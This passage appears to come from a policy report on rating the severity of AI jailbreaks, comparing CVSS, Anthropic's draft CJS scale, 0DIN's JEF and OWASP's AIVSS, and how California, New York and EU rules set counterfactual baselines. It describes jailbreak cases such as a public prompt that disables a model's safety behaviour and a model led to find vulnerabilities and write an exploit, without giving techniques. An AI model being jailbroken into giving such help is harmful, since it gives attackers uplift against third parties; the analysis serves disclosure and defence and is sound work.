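The US government has since moved in the same direction. On June 10, 2026, two days before the order against Fable 5, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and put off the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that CVSS scores had driven priorities for years, and that some low-risk repairs can now wait until a system's next major upgrade. CISA made the change partly because of AI, which it said was increasing the number of known vulnerabilities and shortening the time available to fix them,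 according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

According to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, the deadlines depend on four factors: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers have already exploited the vulnerability, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The rule was designed to go beyond severity, but none of these factors covers whether attackers have another way in.

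### The case for an intrinsic score

Supporters of an intrinsic score would rate a jailbreak by what it unlocks that the same model's safeguards would otherwise block, how reliably it works, and how many kinds of task it works for. Any tester with the technique and access to the model could check the rating. The rating would stay the same when another company released a new model, so people could compare a jailbreak from March with one from September. CVSS base scores have this stability, which Anthropic's scale lacks, as the Log4Shell example showed.

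An intrinsic score also makes it harder for developers to excuse their flaws. A company couldn't lower the severity score of its jailbreak by pointing to a competitor or publishing an open-weight model. If three companies had the same serious flaw, each would get a high rating, whereas the peer baseline would rate all three at zero.

Substitutes would still matter when somebody chooses a response. The best reason to wait until then is that different decisions need different comparisons. A developer that can repair only its own model needs to know what that repair would achieve alone. A government that can get several companies to act needs to know the effect of a joint repair, and someone tracking the total effect of AI needs the no-AI baseline. No single severity score can serve all three, but they can all start from the same stable description of the jailbreak.

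### Why the analogy strains

On the other side, one can argue that a jailbreak is only as severe as what it adds to attackers' existing capabilities. When someone breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patient records, the hospital and its patients have lost something even if the intruder could have got in another way. A jailbreak usually takes nothing from the model's developer. It produces text or code, and the harm comes later, when someone uses that output against third parties they might have attacked by other means.

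CVSS scores would barely reflect this harm. The damage metrics cover the direct consequences of an attack, and analysts should include only outcomes they are confident the attacker can achieve. If an attack crashes a web server, the FIRST user guide treats the effect on the server's users as secondary and leaves it out of the score. If someone attacks a hospital weeks later with code from a jailbroken model, the harm to the hospital is a much less direct consequence.

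An analyst could perhaps record a loss of integrity, because the top rating for integrity covers "a complete loss of protection". But a jailbreak that produced a page from a school chemistry textbook could then score as high as one that produced a new weapon design, if both got past the safeguards completely. To tell them apart, the analyst has to ask what the output adds to what people already have. Anthropic's scale does this with a criterion called capability gain (reproduced by Resilient Cyber), which gives a low score if widely available tools can do the same.

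Server owners also have more control over substitutes than AI developers do. The owner of the server with two holes can repair both and shut the attacker out, so a list that ignores substitutes still leads to the right result. An AI developer can't repair a rival's model, so ranking jailbreaks by intrinsic severity could lead the developer to block many harmless requests for little gain in safety.

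The analogy works much better when a jailbreak gives access to somebody's systems. Resilient Cyber observes that the same technique poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and a model with autonomous access to a company's live infrastructure. If someone tricks a bank's AI assistant into revealing customers' account details, they harm the bank and its customers directly, and they couldn't have got those details from Kimi K3. Other models can replace a jailbroken model's skills, but not its access to private systems, so CVSS's narrow comparison is about right for these jailbreaks.

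### A fixed baseline inside the score

The two positions can be reconciled by scoring severity against a no-AI baseline frozen at a stated date. The argument for stability is an objection to baselines that change over time, so it does not rule this one out. Under this baseline, the chemistry page would get a low severity score and the weapon design a high one. Comparisons with current models would then be made at the response stage.

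Jailbreak reports could usefully label each uplift figure with its baseline, as FIRST wants every CVSS score labeled with the groups of metrics used. "CVSS-B" means base metrics only, and "CVSS-BTE" adds threat and environmental metrics. FIRST's rules also let others add new groups of metrics to CVSS, as long as they leave the existing ones unchanged and keep the final score between 0 and 10.

The harder problem is getting anyone to supply the comparisons with current models. CVSS relies on customers to add what the vendor doesn't know, but Resilient Cyber notes that most never did and expects the same with AI. Customers would find it even harder to do this for jailbreaks, because they can't see the developer's logs, which are the best evidence of whether anyone is using the technique. A forecast like EPSS would need those logs from many companies. If the developer supplies everything itself,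 it also chooses the substitutes people judge its product against, which is another reason to prefer outside testers.

Outsiders also make mistakes when they score severity. In *CVSS is dead to us*, a maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, complains that CISA gave a vulnerability a score of 9.1 after curl's security team had rated it low. The team was judging its own software, but it knew the code far better than CISA did. CISA keeps its scoring data in a public repository, so the maintainer could see the score and propose a correction. People who rate jailbreaks would likewise need to publish the inputs to their scores, though they would have to keep the technique itself private.

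## Severity scales built for jailbreaks

Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers will therefore probably always have jailbreaks to fix, and they need a way to decide which are most urgent. CVSS would rank jailbreaks without regard to attackers' other options. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale instead gives its lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to those options, however reliably it works.

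### How CJS turns a jailbreak into a level

Anthropic published the draft in early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners were working on the scale with Anthropic. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

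Testers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (the top score, 4) | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on only one vulnerability (scores 0) |
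| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs a lot of effort and skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (scores 0) |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak could therefore greatly help a professional hacker but require such careful prompting that few hackers could use it. Wrong answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 20 vulnerabilities and only one is real, someone has to identify it, and anyone who can do that needed less help to begin with.

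The emphasis on experts is a drawback because, in Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures, less skilled criminals account for most of the harm AI adds over a world without it. A jailbreak that helped thousands of them do what professionals have done for years might never get the top score for capability gain.

Testers add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They can then raise the level at their discretion but not lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it are an output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other open ones. If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

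*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) that anyone could find in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The ban on lowering a level protects against a developer understating the severity of its own flaw at the last step, but the developer can still do so on the first axis by counting more things as existing tools.

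### Which existing tools count

Anthropic has described the comparison in two ways. Under its June criteria, as reproduced by Resilient Cyber, a jailbreak would score low on capability gain if widely available tools, "including other, weaker AI models", could reach the same capability. In the July draft, Anthropic instead listed scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input to make it fail), public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources".

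| Wording | Baseline it implies |
| --- | --- |
| June | Open-weight, plus peer for weaker rivals |
| July, if only ordinary security software counts | Close to no-AI, but with today's software |
| July, if any model on public offer counts | Open-weight and peer |

If "weaker" is taken literally, the June wording oddly excludes stronger models from the comparison. In the running example, the flawed model gets attackers to 50% and the best open-weight model gets them to 30%. The flaw would add 1 percentage point if a rival got them to 49%, but 20 points if the rival got them to 51%, because the stronger rival would not count. Anthropic presumably meant to include even weaker models, not to exclude stronger ones.

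The July list is more ambiguous because it names only ordinary software. A tester who read it literally could compare the flaw with a baseline near the 10% that attackers manage without AI. But the rest of the document suggests that the baseline still includes other AI models. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, treat a search for vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can already do it. Mitchell also includes existing models among the tools that reduce a jailbreak's score. Anthropic most likely dropped the mention of AI models without intending to change the baseline.

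Neither version specifies whether a rival model with working safeguards counts toward the baseline. The July draft refers to tools to which attackers "already have access", which could sensibly be read to exclude such a model. Attackers who can use the rival's website still can't get help that its model refuses to give. If the 45% rival in the example reliably refused, the attacker would fall back on the open-weight model, and the flaw would add 20 percentage points instead of 5.

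*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that attackers can bypass some frontier models' safeguards far more cheaply than others', so testers can't treat "other frontier models" as a single existing tool. Open-weight models are easier to classify. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from the data company Scale AI on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time and the best two less than 1%. An attacker can therefore get many violating answers from an open model without a jailbreak, though those answers may not be useful.

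The capability gain is zero only if the substitute is also nearly as good. According to Mitchell, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. If a weak model takes a week of attempts to find a vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds in an hour, the jailbreak still saves substantial time. By this standard, the tests Anthropic ran on Amazon's finding in June were incomplete, because it published no success rates or times for the other models.

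### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the logging tool Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, to show how the baseline moves. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered it on 24 November 2021, and it immediately received the maximum CVSS score of 10, according to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*. The security company Rapid7 still listed it at 10 in an analysis last updated in June 2026.

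The CJS draft describes three hypothetical jailbreaks that all lead a model to find the same vulnerability, Log4Shell. Two take place in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find it, so the capability gain is large. The third takes place today, when every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The zero rule then applies, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

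The two scales give different ratings because the CVSS score describes what an attacker can do to a server that still runs the old version of Log4j, which hasn't changed, while the CJS level describes how much the model helped the attacker do it. A company with an unpatched server should worry about the CVSS score of 10, but the model's developer can reasonably ignore a jailbreak that repeats what a free scanner reports.

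December 2021 is too vague a date for this example, though, because ratings in a fast-moving case need to specify the day. Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, released a fix on December 10, according to Rapid7, and Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell on December 1 would have been extremely valuable to an attacker, but two weeks later it would have added little.

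Alibaba's discovery also raises a question about the assumption that no tool could find the vulnerability, since people found it in November without the hypothetical model. A sufficiently skilled team of attackers could perhaps have found it too, in which case the model would have saved them time rather than given them a new ability. Nearly everyone else would have relied on the model for almost all of the ability to find it.

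Finding Log4Shell before anyone had described it would have shown that a model could discover unknown vulnerabilities. The same output from a present-day model is much weaker evidence of that ability, because the model may have read about Log4Shell in training. Testers therefore shouldn't conclude from this output that the jailbreak is harmless. They need to try it on vulnerabilities that the model can't have read about.

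The 2021 cases also show why testers need discretion. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth and might get a modest total. But Anthropic's grounds for raising a level include a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, which Log4Shell was in early December 2021.

### Rating one flaw under each baseline

The running example shows how much the baseline can change a CJS level. The point values and cut-offs below are invented, and CJS defines capability gain by the quality of the help, not percentage points.

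Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A flaw gets 1 point for capability gain if it adds at least 5 percentage points to attackers' success, 2 points for at least 15, 3 for at least 25, and 4 for at least 35. The other three axes stay fixed at 2 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization, and 2 for discoverability, for a subtotal of 7. Totals of 1 to 4 map to CJS-1, 5 to 8 to CJS-2, 9 to 12 to CJS-3, and 13 to 16 to CJS-4.

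| Baseline | Success without the flaw | Uplift | Capability gain | Total | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-AI | 10% | 40 points | 4 | 11 | CJS-3 |
| Open-weight | 30% | 20 points | 2 | 9 | CJS-3 |
| Peer | 45% | 5 points | 1 | 8 | CJS-2 |
| Peer, with a slightly better rival | 46% | 4 points | 0 | Scoring stops | CJS-0 |

Switching from the no-AI baseline to the peer baseline reduces uplift by 35 percentage points and lowers the rating by one level. Reducing uplift by one more percentage point lowers the rating by two more levels. Without the zero rule, the last row would total 7 and stay at CJS-2.

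A study with human participants could not measure the difference between the last two rows. Distinguishing a 45% success rate from 46% would take about 39,000 people per group, by the formula for uplift studies. So someone would have to judge whether a small gain scores a 1 or a 0, and that person might work for the company that sells the model.

The drop is even larger for the most widespread jailbreaks. Suppose a technique scores the maximum of 4 on each of breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. With a capability gain of 1, it totals 13 and rates CJS-4, but with a gain of 0 it rates CJS-0. If two rivals' models gave attackers the same help and the tester used the peer baseline, the public prompt in Anthropic's CJS-4 example would fall from the top of the scale to the bottom.

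### Why the scale needs a zero rule at all

There is a good reason for the rule. The harm that a jailbreak adds depends roughly on a product:

added harm ≈ capability gain × breadth × ease of weaponization × discoverability

If the capability gain is zero, the product is zero, however broad, easy and public the technique is. If the scores are added instead, a trick that gets a model to recite a school textbook could score 12 points on the other three axes and rate CJS-3 under the invented cut-offs. Anthropic needs the rule to prevent that.

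Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities:

log(added harm) ≈ log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

But a logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero, so a tiny capability gain should pull the total down nearly as far as no gain at all. On a scale of whole points from 0 to 4, a tiny gain lowers the total by only 3 points compared with the maximum score. The zero rule gives the right result when there is no gain, but the total jumps once the gain is even slightly above zero.

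One way to smooth the cliff would be to cap the final level at the capability-gain score, so that a jailbreak with a gain of 1 could never rate above CJS-1. The four rows in the table would then rate CJS-3, CJS-2, CJS-1 and CJS-0. This is closer to multiplying the scores, and a disputed percentage point would move the rating by only one level. But the cap would underrate a jailbreak that gives a small advantage to a very large number of attackers, and the choice of baseline would matter at every level instead of mostly at the lowest.

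A simpler fix is to require evidence for a zero. Testers could give one only when they have named a substitute that attackers can actually use and shown that it completes the same tasks about as reliably. If they don't know, the score would be at least 1. The sharp drop at zero would remain, but a developer could no longer get a zero by assuming that a substitute exists.

### Stopping before anyone has looked further

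The order of scoring is also a problem, because testers score capability gain first and stop if it is zero, before scoring breadth. But testing the technique on more tasks could reveal that it gives access to something dangerous. If the reported examples involve only easy vulnerabilities, testers may give a zero and never try hard ones. The lack of tests on hard vulnerabilities was the main gap in the evidence about Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5.

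Anthropic defines capability gain by how much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker, so a careful tester would look for the most dangerous thing the technique can do, while a hurried one would grade only what was reported. Testing breadth first would remove this risk, but testers would spend more time on jailbreaks that turn out to be trivial.

The draft is unclear about whether testers can use their discretion to raise a level after a zero, though Anthropic could settle this with one sentence. Scoring stops at a zero, which suggests that testers can't. But Anthropic's grounds for raising a level include a weakness with no near-term fix and a dangerous combination with other open jailbreaks, and both could easily apply to a technique that looked harmless by itself.

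The zero rule also fits awkwardly with Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic lists activities that the model should always refuse, including writing ransomware, running the servers that control hacked computers, and sabotaging power or water systems. That list makes no comparison with other models. If a jailbreak got Fable 5 to write ransomware that an open-weight model writes just as well, it could rate CJS-0 even though the safeguards failed to stop something Anthropic prohibits.

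Both decisions can be reasonable. Anthropic may want to refuse ransomware requests on principle, or because refusing barely affects honest users, while accepting that a single failure makes little real-world difference. But a reader who sees only "CJS-0" might think the safeguards had worked.

For vulnerability finding, the comparison with other models affects the safeguards themselves. As competitors' models improve at this, Anthropic would want to allow more searches, because more of them would be ones that "other models or tools can already do". A search that required a jailbreak in March might be allowed by September. This is good for defenders, who do most of this work. But if competitors set their safeguards in the same way, each company's release gives the others a reason to permit more. Risk can then accumulate gradually, as described earlier, through ordinary product settings and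 without anyone reporting a flaw.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has since proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, November 10, 2026). Those criteria closely resemble capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft.

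The resemblance doesn't show which baseline the Forum uses, because any scale that scores capability gains still has to specify which tools the gains are measured against. The Forum knew that such comparisons go out of date. Nine months earlier, its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) cited the changing security landscape as one reason it is hard to set thresholds for extreme cyber risk, warning that a capability that is advanced today "may become commonplace defensive practice in the future".

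That sentence supports a moving baseline for attackers' tools. It also adds that defenders get a capability too when it becomes common, which CJS handles only indirectly. A jailbreak that finds a certain type of vulnerability loses value both because attackers have other ways to find it and because defenders have already found and repaired many examples. These two effects are worth separating because if attackers have a substitute but defenders have repaired nothing, the jailbreak adds little while the total danger remains high.

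A scale from the Frontier Model Forum has a better chance of becoming a common standard than one company's draft. It would still carry a conflict of interest, because the Forum's members sell the models being rated. Competitors can stop one another from writing rules that favour a single product, but they have less reason to object to a lenient peer baseline, which would lower the severity ratings of flaws in all their models.

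### Scales that ignore attackers' alternatives

Other people have built scales that don't ask what attackers could have done otherwise. One is the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) from 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and needs a quick, consistent way to rank them. Multiplied out, the formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is:

JEF score = 3 × FD + 3 × RT + 2.5 × BV + 1.5 × BM

BV and BM measure how many vendors and models the technique affects, RT measures how well it transfers to other subjects, and FD measures how dangerous the output is. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 10, so the final score runs from 0 to 10.

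JEF gives a jailbreak a higher score if it also works on rival companies' models, whereas the peer baseline gives it a lower one. Suppose, using invented inputs, that a jailbreak scores 0.8 for both RT and FD. If it works on one company's model, with 0.2 for BV and 0.1 for BM, its JEF score is 5.45. If it works on three companies' models, with 0.6 for BV and 0.3 for BM, its score rises to 6.75. Under the peer baseline, the severity of each of the three companies' flaws would fall to zero, because attackers could switch to either of the other two.

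JEF's approach suits an organisation that can alert all three companies and wants to deal with the most widespread jailbreaks first. But JEF is a crude measure of how much a joint repair would help. The score would still be 6.75 if a free open-weight model provided identical help, in which case a joint repair would achieve nothing.

0DIN measures the output by comparing it with what 0DIN expects a harmful answer to contain. According to 0DIN, JEF began with four tests: instructions for making methamphetamine, instructions for making a nerve agent, reproduction of text from Harry Potter, and censorship about Tiananmen Square. By March 2026 it had seven, including fentanyl and anthrax, because people who found a working technique kept applying it to new subjects. The Harry Potter test shows that JEF leaves out the counterfactual entirely. A model that recites a chapter perfectly fully meets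 the test's criteria, even though anyone can borrow the book from a library.

The scoring checks an answer for particular indicators, so anyone with the software should get the same result from the same text. That consistency is valuable when money depends on the score. But the score doesn't show that the instructions would work, since an answer could contain the expected terms and figures and still have an error that ruins the product.

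JEF's formula has the weakness that Anthropic's zero rule addresses. A technique that affected every vendor, model and subject but produced nothing dangerous would score 7 out of 10. 0DIN avoids paying for such techniques by accepting only submissions that score at least 70% on its tests. Both scales therefore set a minimum requirement before the sum counts, but CJS requires evidence that a jailbreak gives attackers something new, while JEF requires only a sufficiently complete harmful answer.

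The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the software-security non-profit OWASP, covers a much wider range of problems than jailbreaks, including model manipulation, poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals. Resilient Cyber reports that it had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026 and first focused on AI agents, which can take actions as well as write answers. It combines severity with factors that affect how easily attackers can exploit a weakness, and works with SSVC's decision trees. In its outline of AIVSS, Resilient Cyber does not mention any comparison with what other models would provide.

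That omission hardly matters when an attacker abuses an agent's access to private systems, because other models can't substitute for that agent, as with the bank's assistant. AIVSS is less suitable when the harm consists of knowledge or code that the attacker takes elsewhere, which is the case CJS addresses.

Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the user's request and the model's response separately, and using both scores to judge how serious a finding is. The two scores distinguish a vague answer to a request for ransomware from a working attack given in reply to an innocent-looking question, whereas a single success rate would combine them. They also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, which none of the four CJS axes covers. Their scores describe the exchange but not the attacker's alternatives.

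| Scale | Effect on the rating if two rivals have the same flaw |
| --- | --- |
| CJS, with the peer baseline | Falls, possibly to CJS-0 |
| CJS, with only ordinary security software as existing tools | None |
| JEF | Rises |
| AIVSS, as Resilient Cyber outlines it | None |
| Oathout and colleagues' two scores | None |

Resilient Cyber considers fragmentation the worst outcome, where every laboratory and regulator uses its own scale and security staff have to translate between them. Judging by the table, translation would often be impossible. No formula converts a JEF score into a CJS level, because a fact that raises one can lower the other. Organisations could still share the underlying observations, such as which tasks the technique unlocked, how often it worked and which other models were tested, and calculate whichever rating they need.

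### Who sets the baseline and settles disputes

Resilient Cyber objects to CJS mainly because the companies being rated own the scale. Resilient Cyber's author would prefer to see the work move to OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI, and considers AIVSS the most natural fit. The author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS, but the objection doesn't depend on AIVSS being the organisation that takes over the scale.

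Anthropic could reply that developers know their models best, hold the logs, and can test a jailbreak within hours. Software vendors also supply base scores for their own products under CVSS. Moving the work to AIVSS wouldn't remove developers' influence, since its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. But they also include people from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, who have no product to protect.

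The comparison with CVSS is also limited, because a developer scoring a jailbreak under CJS has to describe not only its own product but also what its competitors' products can do with the safeguards they have that week. It knows less about those products and has more to gain from overrating them. A vendor scoring its software under CVSS describes only its own product, and anyone with a copy can check the description.

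Disagreements about severity are already common. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that laboratories contest the severity of reports even from FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers and has personal contacts at others. Two weeks after the government's order in the Fable 5 case, CNAS (2026) wrote that the exact severity of the jailbreak was still contested. Anthropic has invited comments on the CJS draft and takes reports of possible Fable 5 jailbreaks through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, but the draft describes no way to appeal a severity level.

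A shared scale could at least narrow these disputes. Amazon, Anthropic and the government could have agreed on three of the four axes and found that they disagreed only about capability gain, specifically whether GPT-5.5 counted as an existing tool. People can investigate that question, but they mostly can't investigate one as broad as "How dangerous is this?"

An outside body could narrow them further by publishing a dated list of substitute models. The list would record which harmful tasks an attacker can complete with each model, how reliably, and what it takes to get past the safeguards. Developers would still score their own jailbreaks, but they would take the baseline from the list, and a researcher who disagreed could repeat the calculation. Adding a new open-weight model to the list would update the baseline for everyone at once.

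The body would have to keep some of this confidential, because a public table of the easiest models to misuse would also help attackers choose one. It could publish the ratings and show the details only to developers and approved testers. Independent researchers would then be unable to check the most important numbers, so they would need a way to have a disputed entry retested by someone other than the company that benefits from it.

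## Which baseline laws and regulators use

California and New York compare the information a model provides with what people could learn without AI. The European Union's code of practice uses open-weight models as the baseline for protecting a model's weights from theft, but not for resisting jailbreaks. The US executive order of June 2, 2026, names no baseline.

### California's exclusion for public information

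California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

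Legislators then excluded any risk from information that "a source other than a foundation model" already makes "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". A foundation model is, roughly, any general-purpose AI model, so the exclusion uses something close to a no-AI baseline. A library book counts as an alternative source, but another foundation model, such as Kimi K2.7, doesn't. If a jailbroken model explained how to make a nerve agent, its developer couldn't use this exclusion by showing that an open-weight model or a rival's model gives the same explanation.

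The baseline has no date, however. If somebody posts a jailbroken model's answer on a public forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, even though a model wrote the post. On that reading, leaks from one model would gradually reduce the legal risk from all the others. Courts must interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes, which counts against this reading but doesn't rule it out.

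The meaning of "form" matters more. In the running example, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 50% with the flawed model. Suppose every fact the model supplies is online, but scattered across 40 papers, and the model picks out the right ones and corrects the attacker's mistakes. If a similar form means the same facts, the exclusion applies and none of the 40 points of uplift count under the law. If it means similarly organised and tailored help, the exclusion doesn't apply. The second reading seems better, because the law is aimed at "expert-level assistance", and much of what an expert adds to published facts is choosing the relevant ones and correcting mistakes.

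The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out an attack itself, even if free software could have done the same.

For cyberattacks, the requirement of no meaningful human oversight matters more than the baseline. A criminal who gets a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack is overseeing it. In Amazon's finding about Fable 5, researchers got the model to find vulnerabilities and write one exploit. That would probably have fallen outside this part of the definition even if no other model could have done the work.

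### What California makes developers do

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The existence of a catastrophic risk doesn't trigger this duty by itself, so a jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone gets hurt normally falls outside it, however much uplift the jailbreak gives.

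The law applies to such a jailbreak mainly through the developer's own policy. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their danger thresholds and safeguards, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A baseline that a company chose for itself, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, therefore becomes partly enforceable. The law also gives effect to clauses that let some companies relax their safeguards when a rival is careless, because a company that meets the conditions of such a clause is still following its framework. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

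SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This could apply to a claim that a jailbreak adds nothing because other models give the same help. The exception would protect a company that had tested those models carefully and turned out to be wrong, but not one that knew they had failed to give the same help.

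The maximum penalty under SB 53, one million dollars, is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law defines as a large developer. A stricter classifier could easily cost such a company more than the penalty in lost business. SB 53 gives the state no power to order a repair or take a model offline.

### New York's version

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary.

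New York's amendment (New York State Assembly, 2026) repeats California's exclusion almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the two states share a definition of catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that falls outside one law because of its baseline should therefore fall outside the other.

Enforcement is somewhat stricter in New York. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including further reporting requirements. It could perhaps require developers to report serious jailbreaks before anyone is harmed, and it would then have to choose a baseline for judging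 which jailbreaks are serious.

The act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. This seems to give the peer baseline limited support. A developer could blame the attacker, or a company whose model the attacker also used, but would find it harder to blame a rival whose model the attacker could have used but didn't, because that rival played no part in the attack.

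### Europe's exemption for models weaker than open ones

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies that voluntarily sign it a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its stated objectives (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the act calls models with "systemic risk". The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

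The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, separates two kinds of protection that people often confuse. Security mitigations (Commitment 6) stop people from stealing or leaking the model's weights. Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) limit what the model does for its users and must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which explicitly includes jailbreaking.

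Commitment 6 uses open-weight models as its baseline. A model is entirely exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one.

Commitment 5 has no such exemption. A company can't excuse weak resistance to jailbreaks just by showing that an open-weight model is more capable.

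Treating theft and jailbreaks differently is hard to justify by counterfactual reasoning alone. If stealing the weaker model gives an attacker nothing new, jailbreaking it shouldn't either. One practical defence is that jailbreaks are much easier than theft, so the open-weight baseline is more realistic for thieves than for jailbreakers. An attacker who can break into a company's servers can surely run an open-weight model, but an amateur who copies a prompt from a forum may not be able to.

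The Code doesn't specify how to decide whether one model is inferior to another. Suppose a closed model scores 80 on a biology test and 40 on a cyber test, and the best open-weight model scores 65 on both. The closed model is inferior on average (60 against 65), but a thief would get better biological help from it than from any open-weight model. The exemption makes sense only if a model must be inferior in every dangerous area. Companies are asked to interpret the Code's commitments in light of their purpose, which supports this stricter reading.

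A model can also become exempt as the market changes. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, so a model that needs protection against theft in January could qualify for the exemption by August. Few companies would dismantle their security then, because they would need it for the next model.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

The Code has a separate comparison for models that resemble one already judged acceptable. A company may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if all of the following hold:

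1. It foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The company then does not need outside evaluators, and it does not have to publish a summary of its risk report if the model qualifies. It must still have adequate safeguards and report serious incidents.

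The conditions on the reference model prevent most of the excuses that the peer baseline allows. There must be no reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable, so a careless rival's model doesn't qualify. The company must also know the reference model well enough to assess it fully. The Code assumes this only for the company's own models and those for which it has all the necessary information, including the weights. In practice, most companies will compare a new model with their own older ones.

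A model that was on sale before the chapter came out in July 2025 can also serve as a reference if it meets the other conditions. This in effect fixes the baseline at mid-2025, which is much more permissive than OpenAI's 2021 date. Any danger those models had added by then counts as part of the baseline, unless there is reason to think it was unacceptable.

Small increases in capability could still accumulate. A model that passes because its increase was minor can itself become a reference once the company has completed its assessment and reported to the AI Office, which supervises these companies for the European Commission. The next model could then add another minor increase. A different part of the Code should stop this accumulation by requiring companies to define risk tiers in terms of capability and decide in advance what each tier requires, although the companies write the tiers themselves.

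If a jailbreak shows that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, the company can no longer rely on comparisons with that model. For every model that relied on one, it then has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. One flaw in an old model could therefore require more work on several newer ones, even if nobody has jailbroken them yet.

### When the Code requires a withdrawal

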